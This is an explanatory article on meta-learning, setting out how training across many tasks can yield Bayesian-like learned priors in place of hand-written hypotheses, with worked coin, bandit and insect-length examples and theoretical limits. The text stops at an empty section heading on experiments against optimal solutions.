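# Learned priors in meta-learning and whether they can replace hand-designed hypotheses

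## Priors, inductive biases and learning across many tasks

Meta-learning methods train a machine-learning system on many related tasks so that it learns new ones faster. The system comes to each new task with expectations about which patterns are likely, which actions tend to be rewarded, and how quickly conditions change. Statisticians call such expectations a prior. Traditionally, experts specify a prior by hand, listing hypotheses and assigning them probabilities. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have argued that a system can learn its prior through training instead. This idea also interests psychologists, because many models of human thought rely on hand-written priors.

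### Why data alone never settle a generalisation

Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) points out that 29 fits too, since the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first four values of t and 29 for the fifth. The formula is t plus the product (t−1)(t−2)(t−3)(t−4), which is zero at each of the first four places and 24 at the fifth. Multiplying that product by a constant c leaves the first four terms unchanged but makes the fifth 5 + 24c, which can be any number. Longer sequences are just as ambiguous, because the same method works for ten terms with a product of ten factors.

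So something other than the data makes 5 the better answer. This is usually called inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) used "bias" about as broadly, and noted that a learner without it classifies unseen cases no better than by random guessing.

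Bayesian statistics expresses this idea in probabilities. A hypothesis is a possible account of how a task's data arise, and the prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the hypotheses before seeing any of those data. In a simple example, there are only two hypotheses, "count upwards" and the formula above, with prior probabilities of 99% and 1%. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the results to sum to one. Both hypotheses gave 1, 2, 3, 4 a probability of one, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. The learner's forecast for the next number, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by each hypothesis's probability given the data so far. It therefore gives 5 a probability of 99% and 29 a probability of 1%. Only the prior separates the two hypotheses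 until the learner sees a fifth number, which would settle the question.

A prior is only one form of inductive bias. The design of a neural network is another. For example, networks for images are often built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The choice of which hypotheses to consider is also a source of bias, because a hypothesis that is left out effectively has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

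### Writing the prior by hand

In the traditional approach, an expert lists the hypotheses, assigns their probabilities and chooses a method for computing what follows from them. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A biologist has measured three specimens of a new insect species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. The biologist assumes that lengths within a species follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that the average lengths of insect species follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are somewhat unrealistic. Each possible average length for the new species is a hypothesis, and the bell curve of average lengths is the prior over these hypotheses.

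The three specimens average 14.3 cm and the prior pulls the estimate towards 10 cm, so the forecast for the fourth insect centres on about 13.8 cm. A biologist who had expected larger insects beforehand would forecast a larger fourth insect from the same three measurements.

Psychologists build models of human learning in the same way. Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, describe a child who tests batteries by putting them into a circuit with a small light. With two batteries there are four possible causal structures: neither is good, only one is (which can happen in two ways), or both are. The child may also be unsure how good batteries combine, since some lights need only one and others need two. Jiang and Lucas call beliefs about how causes combine "overhypotheses", meaning abstract beliefs, learned from earlier problems, about which hypotheses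 to expect in new ones. Their model allows 400 such rules of combination, all from one mathematical family they chose. With two batteries, the four structures and 400 rules make 1,600 combined hypotheses, and every further battery doubles the number. The model learns across tasks by shifting probability among the 400 rules as evidence comes in, but it cannot add a kind of rule that its designers left out.

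In formal causal inference, an expert supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Suppose people who exercise more have healthier hearts. Age may explain some of this, if younger people exercise more and would have healthier hearts anyway. Age is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither causes the other. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain the standard method. The expert draws arrows from age to exercise, from age to health and from exercise to health, and attaches probabilities to them. The rules of do-calculus then show how to compute the effect of an intervention, which means setting exercise from outside so that age no longer influences it. Here, one finds the average health of people who exercise a given amount at each age, then averages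 those results using the age distribution of the whole population. Using the age distribution of the people who actually exercise that much would only reproduce the correlation. The calculation follows mechanically from the graph and its probabilities, so a wrong graph gives a wrong answer.

### Learning the prior from tasks

Meta-learning draws its training tasks from a task distribution, which is a collection of tasks and their frequencies. A slow outer loop adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) over thousands or millions of tasks, while a fast inner loop adapts to each individual task.

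Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, describe an early experiment small enough to follow in full. They trained a recurrent network, which has a memory because it feeds its internal signals back into itself, on a long series of episodes. Each episode used one of the sixteen functions that take two true-or-false inputs and return one true-or-false output, such as AND, OR and XOR. The network was not told which function was in use. In each episode it received 256 random input pairs, one at a time, each with the correct answer to the previous pair. An ordinary training method adjusted the weights to reduce the errors over the whole series.

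After training, the network could learn a new function without changing its weights. In a new episode, it made errors for about ten steps and then answered correctly, because the signals circulating in its memory had identified the function. This is close to the fastest possible, since there are four possible input pairs and random draws take a little over eight steps on average to show all four. The researchers found that the memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the sixteen functions. The network had built this list of hypotheses from the training episodes, without being given one. For a family of curves with three parameters, it stored three continuous values instead.

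Younger and colleagues attribute the difference between ordinary learning and meta-learning to the choice of training data. A network trained only on examples of AND learns AND. Learning how to identify the current function helps only when the same network is trained, with the same method, on many functions.

Methods of this type are called memory-based meta-learning, because the inner loop runs in the network's memory or, in more recent designs, in the stretch of input that the network can consult. A different method keeps gradient descent, the standard procedure of changing weights step by step in the direction that reduces error, as the inner loop too. The best-known version is MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML looks for a good starting point. If θ stands for the starting weights, the inner loop takes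 one step (or a few) on a handful of examples from task i:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the error on task i, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the step size. The outer loop then tests the adapted weights θᵢ′ on new examples from the same task and adjusts the starting weights θ to reduce the error after adaptation across tasks. These starting weights hold what the system has learned about the task distribution.

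Finn and colleagues saw practical advantages in MAML. It works with any model that gradient descent can train, it can keep improving if a new task offers more data, and in their tests it beat the recurrent approach at classifying images from a few examples. Ortega and colleagues note a drawback, that the designer has fixed the inference step in advance as a few steps of gradient descent. A memory-based network can in principle learn any rule for updating on evidence that its architecture can express. For this reason, Binz and colleagues hold that, of the main varieties of meta-learning, only learning entire learning algorithms leads to Bayes-optimal learners, which no other learner can beat on average under a given prior. The case for replacing hand-written priors therefore applies to memory-based systems.

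### From learned bias to learned reinforcement learning

Researchers have long wanted to automate the choice of bias. Utgoff and Mitchell wanted a program to detect when its vocabulary could not express a concept, such as "odd integer", and to add the missing term. By the late 1990s the subject had a name and a reference volume, *Learning to Learn*, with an introduction by Thrun and Pratt (1998). Later authors took from that book a working definition of meta-learning, in which a learner facing a series of related tasks improves faster on each new task, on average, than it did on earlier ones.

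Jonathan Baxter developed much of the early theory in papers from about 1997 to 2000, whose online copies carry later dates. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) objects that bias usually comes from the skill and insight of experts, and so is limited by what they know and can pass on. He places the learner in an "environment", a probability distribution over related tasks, and gives it a family of hypothesis spaces, each a set of candidate solutions. The learner samples some tasks and looks for a space that contains good solutions to them. Baxter proved that, under certain restrictions on the family, a space that does well on enough training tasks will probably do well on new tasks from the same environment.

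When a learner must find a set of features for a neural network, Baxter's upper bound on the examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks. The term a is what a learner would need if it already had the right features, and b measures how complicated the available feature sets are. With a hundred tasks, b adds only a hundredth of its value to the bound for each task, and the bound approaches a as more tasks are added. In one experiment that Baxter reports, a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was used unchanged to learn 2,600 characters that were not in its training set.

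Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, describes the aim as having the learner learn its features "instead of guessing them". Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, gives a Bayesian version of the theory that treats the environment as an "objective prior" from which each task is drawn. A learner that sees enough tasks can therefore infer the true prior. But someone still has to supply a set of possible priors that includes the true one, just as someone has to supply the family of hypothesis spaces in the non-Bayesian version.

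In 2001, Hochreiter and his co-workers showed that ordinary training could produce a learning procedure inside a recurrent network, as in the Boolean experiment. Their networks received the right answer after every guess. In November 2016, two groups independently extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent receives only rewards and must discover which actions earn them.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind trained a recurrent network across many tasks, feeding it its own last action and the resulting reward. They froze the weights for testing, so any further learning had to happen in the network's memory. They call the task distribution "the prior". One task was a bandit problem, a choice among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. The agent had five pulls and eleven arms. Of the first ten arms, one paid 5 and the rest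 paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the size of its payout revealed which arm paid 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once, giving up some immediate reward, and then pulled the arm that paid 5 every time. Two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms failed to use the clue.

Learned expectations could also mislead agents. In another set of two-armed bandits, the chance of a payout on one arm was always one minus the chance on the other, so a pull of either arm gave information about both. Agents trained on these linked arms did better on them than agents trained on independent arms, but this training hurt their performance when Wang and colleagues tested them on independent arms.

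Game-playing agents in 2016 needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while a person needed two hours. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) attributed this gap largely to the lack of a good prior, a diagnosis that the later debate took up. Bayesian reinforcement learning could in theory provide such a prior, but its exact calculations are intractable in all but the simplest cases. Duan and colleagues instead proposed training a recurrent network on a distribution of tasks that reflects "the prior that we would like to distill into the agent". On random bandit problems, the network performed almost as well as algorithms that people had designed for these problems, but fell noticeably short on the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls. The same network closed that gap when it was trained to imitate the stronger algorithm, which suggests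 that it had the capacity and that the outer training loop had failed to find the solution.

### The argument for replacing hand-written hypotheses

Binz and colleagues build on Ortega and colleagues and make the fullest case, with psychology in mind.

1. Good priors are hard to write down.
2. Exact inference with a good prior is often intractable, even for someone who has one.
3. Training across tasks yields a system that acts as if it had the right prior and did the inference.
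4. So the expert's list of hypotheses can be dispensed with.

Binz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of writing priors with a 2015 model of how people learn mathematical functions. Its builders had to specify which functions people expect to encounter, and chose 98.8% linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% other non-linear functions. The model worked well, but nobody knows how often such functions occur in life, or whether the three kinds cover what people have in mind. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished "small worlds", in which one knows all the options and their probabilities, from "large worlds", in which one does not, and critics of Bayesian models of the mind say that most problems of interest involve large worlds. Sometimes the main obstacle is the likelihood rather than the prior. An insect's length depends on climate, genetics and age, and no one could write a formula for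 the probability of a given length, though anyone can measure insects.

Exact Bayesian inference can become intractable because the rescaling step in Bayes' rule has to include every hypothesis, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. Binz and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the bell-curve prior on insect length with an exponential curve, but that case still has a manageable solution. The doubling of hypotheses with each added battery is a better example. Standard approximate methods repeat a long computation whenever new data arrive, whereas a meta-trained network does its heavy computing during training and then needs only one run per case, an approach called amortised inference. Binz and colleagues grant that intractability by itself doesn't favour meta-learning over other approximations, at least as an account of how people think.

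The argument depends mostly on the claim about training. That claim has a proof, but the number sequence gives the intuition. Suppose that 99% of the training sequences that begin 1, 2, 3, 4 continue with 5, and 1% continue with 29. A network penalized for putting probability on the wrong number does best over the long run by putting 99% on 5 and 1% on 29. A Bayesian with the matching prior would make the same forecast, but the network can make it without explicitly representing a prior. On this account, the "right" prior is the mixture of tasks in the training data.

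The claim that learned priors can replace hand-designed hypotheses can mean two different things. On the weaker reading, nobody has to write the inference procedure, but someone still decides which kinds of task to generate and how often, and training turns those decisions into a working learner. Ortega and colleagues describe their method this way. The programs that generate the training sequences become the system's hypotheses, and the designer sets the probability of drawing each one. This still helps, because a designer who can simulate a process doesn't have to derive formulas for it.

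On a strong reading, no one needs to choose the hypotheses either. Binz and colleagues mean this when they say that meta-learning can work where the inference problem cannot be posed, because it needs only samples. They imagine training on a large database of insect measurements from many species, or on a collection of decisions that people actually face, so that the frequencies come from the world rather than from an expert. The strong reading therefore requires a supply of tasks that nobody had to design and whose mixture resembles what the system will meet later, which the weak reading does not.

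Some experiments do not fit neatly under either reading. Dasgupta and colleagues trained an agent to reason about causes with "no notion of causality" explicitly given to it, which sounds like the strong reading. But they also generated every training task from a causal graph with five variables and arrows of three possible strengths, in a format they specified.

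## Theory: why training across tasks produces Bayesian prediction

There is a short proof that training can replace a hand-written prior. Ortega and colleagues apply a standard result from information theory to a network that trains on many tasks without being told which task it is facing. If the network minimizes its average prediction loss, its predictions match those of a Bayesian whose prior is the task distribution.

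### The derivation

Let w(τ) be the frequency of task τ in the task distribution, and let P(x|τ) be the probability that task τ produces the data sequence x. Training repeats five steps:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a task τ with probability w(τ).
3. Draw a sequence of data from that task.
4. Show the network the sequence one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, the network assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that did come.
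5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty.

This penalty is called log-loss. It is close to zero for a confident and correct forecast and grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Write q(x) for the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence, which is the product of its step-by-step forecasts. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total penalty for the sequence is −log q(x). Averaged over tasks and data, the penalty is

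L(q) = Σ_τ w(τ) Σ_x P(x|τ) · (−log q(x))

The last factor does not contain τ, because the network never receives a label for the task. The sum over tasks can therefore come first:

L(q) = −Σ_x ξ(x) log q(x), where ξ(x) = Σ_τ w(τ) P(x|τ)

Here ξ is the mixture over tasks, meaning the probability of seeing x when someone draws a task at random and then draws data from it. The average penalty now splits into two parts:

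L(q) = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖q)

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, the unpredictability that no forecaster can remove. D(ξ‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the mixture's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and ξ are the same. So the network with the lowest possible penalty reproduces the mixture.

In the earlier number example, where 99% of the sequences continued with 5 and the rest with 29, a network that gives 5 a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.081 bits. Lowering that probability to 90% increases the loss to 0.184 bits, and raising it to 99.9% increases the loss to 0.101 bits.

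A mixture may sound like a fixed average over tasks, which would be a poor way to predict any one of them. But its step-by-step forecasts adapt. The forecast for the next symbol is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of the shorter one, and expanding the top of that fraction gives

ξ(next | past) = Σ_τ w(τ | past) · P(next | τ, past), where w(τ | past) = w(τ) P(past|τ) / ξ(past)

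The first expression is the posterior predictive, with tasks in the role of hypotheses, and the second is Bayes' rule. Training requires only sequences and the penalty, so nobody has to compute the weights w(τ | past) during training.

The proof also bounds how much a learner loses by not knowing the task. The mixture gives any sequence at least w(τ) times the probability that task τ gives it. Its total penalty therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the task by at most log(1/w(τ)), however long the sequence is. For the sixteen equally likely Boolean functions in Younger and colleagues' experiment, the bound is four bits.

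Log-loss is convenient here, but other loss functions also work. Under squared error, the best forecast is the expected value of the next observation given the past, which is again an average over tasks weighted by their posterior probability. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) uses squared error, and its result requires a sufficiently flexible class of networks and a global optimum.

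### A worked example with coins

Suppose each task is a coin with an unknown bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, and the training biases are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The posterior predictive then has a simple form:

P(heads next) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After three heads in four tosses, it gives a probability of 4/6, or about 0.67, that the next toss is heads. This is closer to one half than the raw frequency of 0.75 because many different biases could have produced so small a sample.

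Now change only the training coins, so that half have a bias of 0.1 and half a bias of 0.9. A coin with bias 0.9 produces heads, heads, tails, heads with probability 0.0729. A coin with bias 0.1 does so with probability 0.0009. The odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the 0.9 coin, and the forecast is

(81 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 82 ≈ 0.89

The same four tosses now give 0.89 instead of 0.67. The architecture, the penalty and the training procedure can all stay the same.

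Counting shows how training data come to reflect Bayes' rule. In a set of 20,000 training sequences, half come from coins that land heads with probability 0.9 and half from coins that do so with probability 0.1. On average, 729 sequences from the 0.9 coins and 9 from the 0.1 coins begin with heads, heads, tails, heads. Of these 738, about 657, or 89%, continue with heads, so a network that matches the frequency of what follows this opening will forecast 0.89. Few sequences in this group come from the 0.1 coins, which explain the opening badly. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as filtered by Bayes' rule, and they conclude that meta-learning turns a hard problem of probabilistic inference into one of curve fitting.

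Actual counting would soon fail because most long histories never occur twice in training. The network has to fit a function that gives sensible forecasts for histories that were not in its training data, and its architecture affects how well it does so. The learned prior over tasks therefore still depends on biases the designer built into the network.

### What the memory has to hold

At each step, the trained network combines its previous memory state with the latest observation to produce a forecast and a new memory state. The network amortises inference by storing the rule for this step in its fixed weights.

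The memory does not need to store the whole sequence of past tosses. For coins whose biases are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything relevant to the forecast. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 pairs of counts. If every coin has a bias of either 0.1 or 0.9, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough, because each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the 0.9 type by 9 and each tail divides them by 9. The task distribution therefore determines what the memory needs to keep as well as what the forecast should be.

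Ortega and colleagues describe the result as a state machine, a set of memory states with rules for moving between them. They trained a small recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten coin tosses, then plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the triangular grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts. However, the penalty does not guarantee the smallest possible machine, and different training runs can produce machines that make the same forecasts but store the evidence differently.

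### Gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference

MAML, introduced by Finn and colleagues, learns good starting weights and then adapts to new tasks by gradient descent instead of through memory. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that MAML also has a Bayesian interpretation. In this interpretation, each task j has its own weights φⱼ, drawn from a shared prior that depends on the starting weights θ. Empirical Bayes uses the data to determine this prior, choosing θ to make the data from all the tasks as probable as possible, averaged over the possible values of each φⱼ. MAML approximates this by replacing the average over φⱼ with the single value that a few gradient steps reach.

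For linear regression with squared error, the correspondence is exact. Grant and colleagues use an earlier result that a fixed number of gradient steps from θ gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Stopping early keeps the weights near θ, much as the prior would. The width of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the spread of the inputs.

In the insect example from the previous section, the prior centred on 10 cm and the three specimens averaged 14.3 cm, so the forecast was about 13.8 cm. Gradient descent that starts at 10 cm and covers half the remaining distance to that average at each step reaches 12.2, then 13.2, then 13.8 cm, so three steps from a good starting point reproduce the Bayesian estimate almost exactly.

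In deep networks the correspondence is looser, because a few gradient steps may not reach the most probable weights under any prior that someone could write down. Using a single value also discards uncertainty. In the coin example, an adapted model that settled on the 0.9 coin would forecast 0.90, leaving out the small chance that the coin was the other one. The resulting error is small after three heads in four tosses but large after two heads in four, when both coins are equally likely and the right forecast is 0.5. Grant and colleagues proposed putting a bell curve around the single value. This helps represent uncertainty near that value, but one bell curve cannot represent two widely separated possibilities.

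### From prediction to action

An agent that acts also influences which data it sees. Ortega and colleagues give two methods for training such agents, which differ in what the trainer must supply and in the behaviour they produce.

The simpler recipe yields Thompson sampling, a decision rule from 1933. A Thompson sampler picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Training a network to do this requires an expert for every training task, meaning a policy that already acts well in that task. The network acts, observes the result, and is penalized by log loss for differing from what the expert would have done. The coin result applies here, with expert actions in place of coin tosses. Because the network isn't told which task it faces, it minimizes its expected loss by mixing the experts' policies,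 weighting each by the probability of its task given the observations so far.

During training, the network's own actions must determine what happens next, while the expert's actions are used only to compute the penalty. An expert's choices reveal which task it is in, so a network trained on histories full of expert actions would learn to treat those actions as evidence of the task. Later, it would also treat its own guesses as evidence. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by treating the agent's past actions as interventions, so that only observations count as evidence of the task.

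The other recipe aims to produce a Bayes-optimal agent, which earns the highest expected reward under the task distribution. It requires a reward function but no experts. The network estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward expected if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the sum of the reward that follows and the estimated value of the next action. The trainer starts the agent acting almost at random and gradually makes it favour the actions with the highest estimated values, so that it has time to try poor-looking actions before it settles on a policy.

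In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, a Thompson sampler earns much less than a Bayes-optimal agent because it cannot value an action purely for the information it brings. One of the ten ordinary arms pays 5, and the eleventh arm is useful only because it reveals which one. An expert who already knows which arm pays 5 never pulls the eleventh, so a Thompson sampler never does either. It tries the ordinary arms one after another and earns 11 on average over five pulls. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the eleventh arm once and then collects 5 four times, for a total of at least 20.

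The better agent is harder to train. Nobody can show the network the right actions, because training is supposed to find them, and the data the network learns from depend on its current policy. The guarantee holds only if training reaches the optimum, and later studies of exploration cast doubt on whether it does.

More recent work has removed the need for experts in Thompson sampling. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) trains a model to predict sequences of outcomes, then uses it to fill in the outcomes the agent has not observed. The agent chooses whichever action looks best in the completed record. Because the model samples the missing outcomes from its forecasts, the choice works like a draw from the posterior. The paper bounds the agent's regret, which is the reward it forgoes by not knowing the best action from the start. The bound is the regret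 the agent would have if the learned model were correct, plus a penalty for the model's excess prediction loss. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the approach to decisions that depend on context, such as the features of a particular user. In both papers, a better predictor gives a tighter regret bound.

### The conditions of the theorem

The result for prediction depends on four conditions:

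- The network's architecture can represent the optimal predictor.
- Its memory can hold a sufficient statistic for every history it may meet.
- Training finds the optimum.
- Test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks.

If the architecture is too limited to represent the mixture, training can at best find the available predictor with the smallest average divergence from it. This average is over the training distribution, so the remaining errors tend to occur in rare tasks and histories, where they add little to the average.

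Memory becomes a problem when few histories lead to the same predictions. For coin tosses, a network only has to store the numbers of heads and tails, but in the worst case the number of states it must distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The network may also predict poorly on sequences longer than those it was trained on. If it was trained on ten tosses, it was never penalised for errors in an eleventh forecast, so that forecast depends on how well its updating rule generalises.

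Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the minimum "very strong". Real networks get close at best, and a network that is close on average can still make large errors on rare tasks. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) quantify these errors for a network whose average penalty exceeds the minimum by η bits per sequence. Averaged over the training distribution, the network's total squared error exceeds the exact Bayesian predictor's by at most 0.69η, but on a single task with frequency w, the excess can be of the order of η/w.

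The proof builds a predictor that is perfect except in one rare situation. One task accounts for one training sequence in a million and always produces the same string of zeros and ones, whose opening no other task shares. After this opening, the predictor guesses at random for 1,000 steps. Each guess adds one bit to the penalty, but because the task is so rare, the average penalty rises by only a thousandth of a bit. On that task, the guesses add 500 to the total squared error, while the exact Bayesian predictor's total stays below 14. A developer who looked only at the average penalty would hardly notice the fault.

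Li and Teng constructed this as a worst case, and real networks need not fail so badly. Still, the result weakens any inference from good average performance to good performance on a particular rare task. It also suggests that a developer could reduce the risk for an important family of tasks by giving it a larger share λ of the training data. The possible excess error for that family then becomes of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. This weakens the guarantee for all other tasks. It also requires someone to know which rare tasks are important, which is a judgement about the prior.

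A low expected penalty also does not show how losses are spread. Ortega and colleagues note that minimising an average produces risk-neutral strategies, which can be brittle when the training simulator is an imperfect copy of the world.

### How many tasks and how much data

The derivation averages over every possible task and sequence, whereas real training uses a finite sample. For the finite case, Baxter's theorem about choosing a hypothesis space gives a sufficient number of tasks and of examples per task. The learner needs enough tasks to identify what the environment is like and enough examples to identify each task. When a neural network computes the features, the sufficient number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of weights in the layers that compute them.

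Baxter does not assume that any available space contains a perfect solution to every task, so the theory makes a weaker assumption here than the Bayesian derivation does. However, it guarantees only that the chosen space contains a good hypothesis, which the learner still has to find from the new task's data. The general bound is also very conservative. For an error tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it calls for about 130,000 tasks even in the simplest case, far more than the 400 Japanese characters that were enough in practice. The bound is more useful for showing how the requirements grow than for estimating how many tasks a project needs.

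Baxter's guarantee covers the average over tasks, so performance can still be very poor on some of them, but the average limits how common those tasks can be. If the best available hypotheses have an average error of at most 0.02, then no more than a tenth of tasks can have an error of 0.2 or above.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, connect finite training data directly to the Bayesian target. They study in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In their set-up, each training prompt comes from one of several families of functions, such as linear or curved ones. The prompt lists inputs with noisy outputs, and the model must predict the function's value at a new input. Under squared error, the average loss splits exactly into two parts:

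loss = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayes-optimal prediction. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the function that remains, even for the optimal predictor, given the examples. More training can reduce the gap but not the variance, which only more examples from the current task can reduce.

For a simplified transformer that averages the features of its examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

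m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, m is the number of features the model computes, d is the dimension of an example, and s (at most 1) measures how smoothly the optimal prediction changes with the examples. More features make the optimal predictor easier to approximate but require more data to fit. Longer prompts help with fitting, since p and N appear as a product, but they don't reduce the last term, so more examples per task cannot replace training on many tasks.

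The posterior variance also has two sources: uncertainty about which family the function belongs to, and uncertainty about which function in that family it is. The uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example favours the true family on average. A rare family takes longer to identify because it starts with a smaller prior probability. The uncertainty within the family contributes at most the error that the best method for that family would have on the family's hardest function.

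In experiments with a standard GPT-2-style transformer, the Bayes gap shrank as either N or p grew. A formula combining both accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas using only one accounted for 3% or less. After only a few examples, the trained model also approached the accuracy of a predictor that knew the right family. Wakayama and Suzuki treat these results as support for the bound's general form, not its exact constants. Their theorem on the gap covers only the simplified transformer, so the experiments are the main reason to think the same pattern holds in ordinary transformers.

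### Tasks outside the training distribution

A prior that is somewhat wrong does limited harm if it gives some probability to every task that occurs at test time. Li and Teng consider a test distribution in which no task is more than C times as common as in training. Compared with a Bayesian who knows the new frequencies, the network's extra squared error over a whole sequence is of the order of log C + Cη. With C = 8, their bound is about 2.1 for an exact predictor, however long the sequence. If the network's average penalty is a thousandth of a bit above the minimum, the bound rises to 2.3. But if a test task never occurred in training, no value of C is large enough, so the bound doesn't apply.

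In the coin example, a predictor can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still forecast badly if its prior excludes the true bias. Suppose its prior contains only biases of 0.1 and 0.9, and the coin's bias is 0.6. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds favor 0.9 over 0.1 by more than a billion billion to one, so the predictor forecasts heads with a probability of 0.9. Further tosses only strengthen this conclusion. Its excess penalty is about 0.45 bits per toss, compared with 0.03 for someone who always forecasts 0.5. A predictor that applies Bayes' rule to a uniform prior would forecast 0.598 after the same 100 tosses.

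These figures describe an exact Bayesian. A trained network might do better or worse, because training almost never produced a history like this one and so had little effect on how the network responds to it. We can't tell from the theorem which will happen. Wakayama and Suzuki give a guarantee for changes in the inputs, but not for new kinds of functions. If the inputs change while the distribution of functions stays the same, the Bayes gap grows by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change.

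A prior can cover tasks that never appeared in training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, point out that if the training biases are uniformly distributed, a particular bias that never came up is not new in any important sense. A task is new in their sense if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. They admit that this is hard to judge for large language models, because nobody knows their training mixture in detail.

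Their experiments also show that changing a network's input can't always change the prior it learned in training. They trained networks on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tried to adapt them by placing a short, optimised artificial input, called a prefix, before the tosses. With a prefix of six learned vectors, the networks predicted a single coin of bias 0.2 as well as possible. When the target was an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, no prefix of that length reached the optimum, and lengthening it to 25 vectors did not help, but retraining all the weights did reach the optimum. Genewein and colleagues explain that tosses narrow a uniform prior towards a single bias and can never leave it with two separate peaks. Input can select among the possibilities in a network's prior, but giving the network a different prior may require new training.

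The result therefore replaces the question of where the prior comes from with the question of how to choose the tasks. Baxter anticipated this objection. The family of hypothesis spaces available to the learner is itself a bias, which Baxter calls "hyper-bias", and if no space in the family suits the environment, no amount of training will help. Baxter replies that hyper-bias is often much easier to choose than the bias itself. An expert who cannot say which features matter may still be confident that a suitable set exists, and can leave a large network to find it. This reply is persuasive for features but less so for the task distribution, because in the coin example two reasonable-looking collections of coins lead to quite different forecasts. Ortega and colleagues write that meta-learning "crucially relies on the skillful design of the class of tasks", and they knew of no adequate formal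 language for describing how tasks are structured.

Ortega and colleagues also describe how tasks could arise without a designer. If a learner with finite memory reads one endless stream of data from a single source, at least one of its memory states must keep recurring. Cutting the stream wherever that state recurs gives a series of episodes that all start with the same memory, though the source may be in a different condition each time. To the learner these episodes look like separate tasks, so ordinary training on the stream becomes training across tasks. This is the closest the theory comes to the strong reading, on which nobody has to choose the hypotheses. But they acknowledge that it is hard to control what the system learns this way. There would also be no list of the tasks in its prior, which makes it hard to tell in advance whether the prior covers a new problem.

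## Experiments against known optimal solutions

The Bayesian result holds for a network that has reached the lowest possible average penalty, and ordinary training may stop well short of that. Researchers can measure the shortfall on problems simple enough to have a known best solution. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind compared trained networks with the known best solutions on fourteen tasks. They also checked whether the networks' memories tracked the same quantities as a Bayesian calculation.

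### Fourteen tasks with exact solutions

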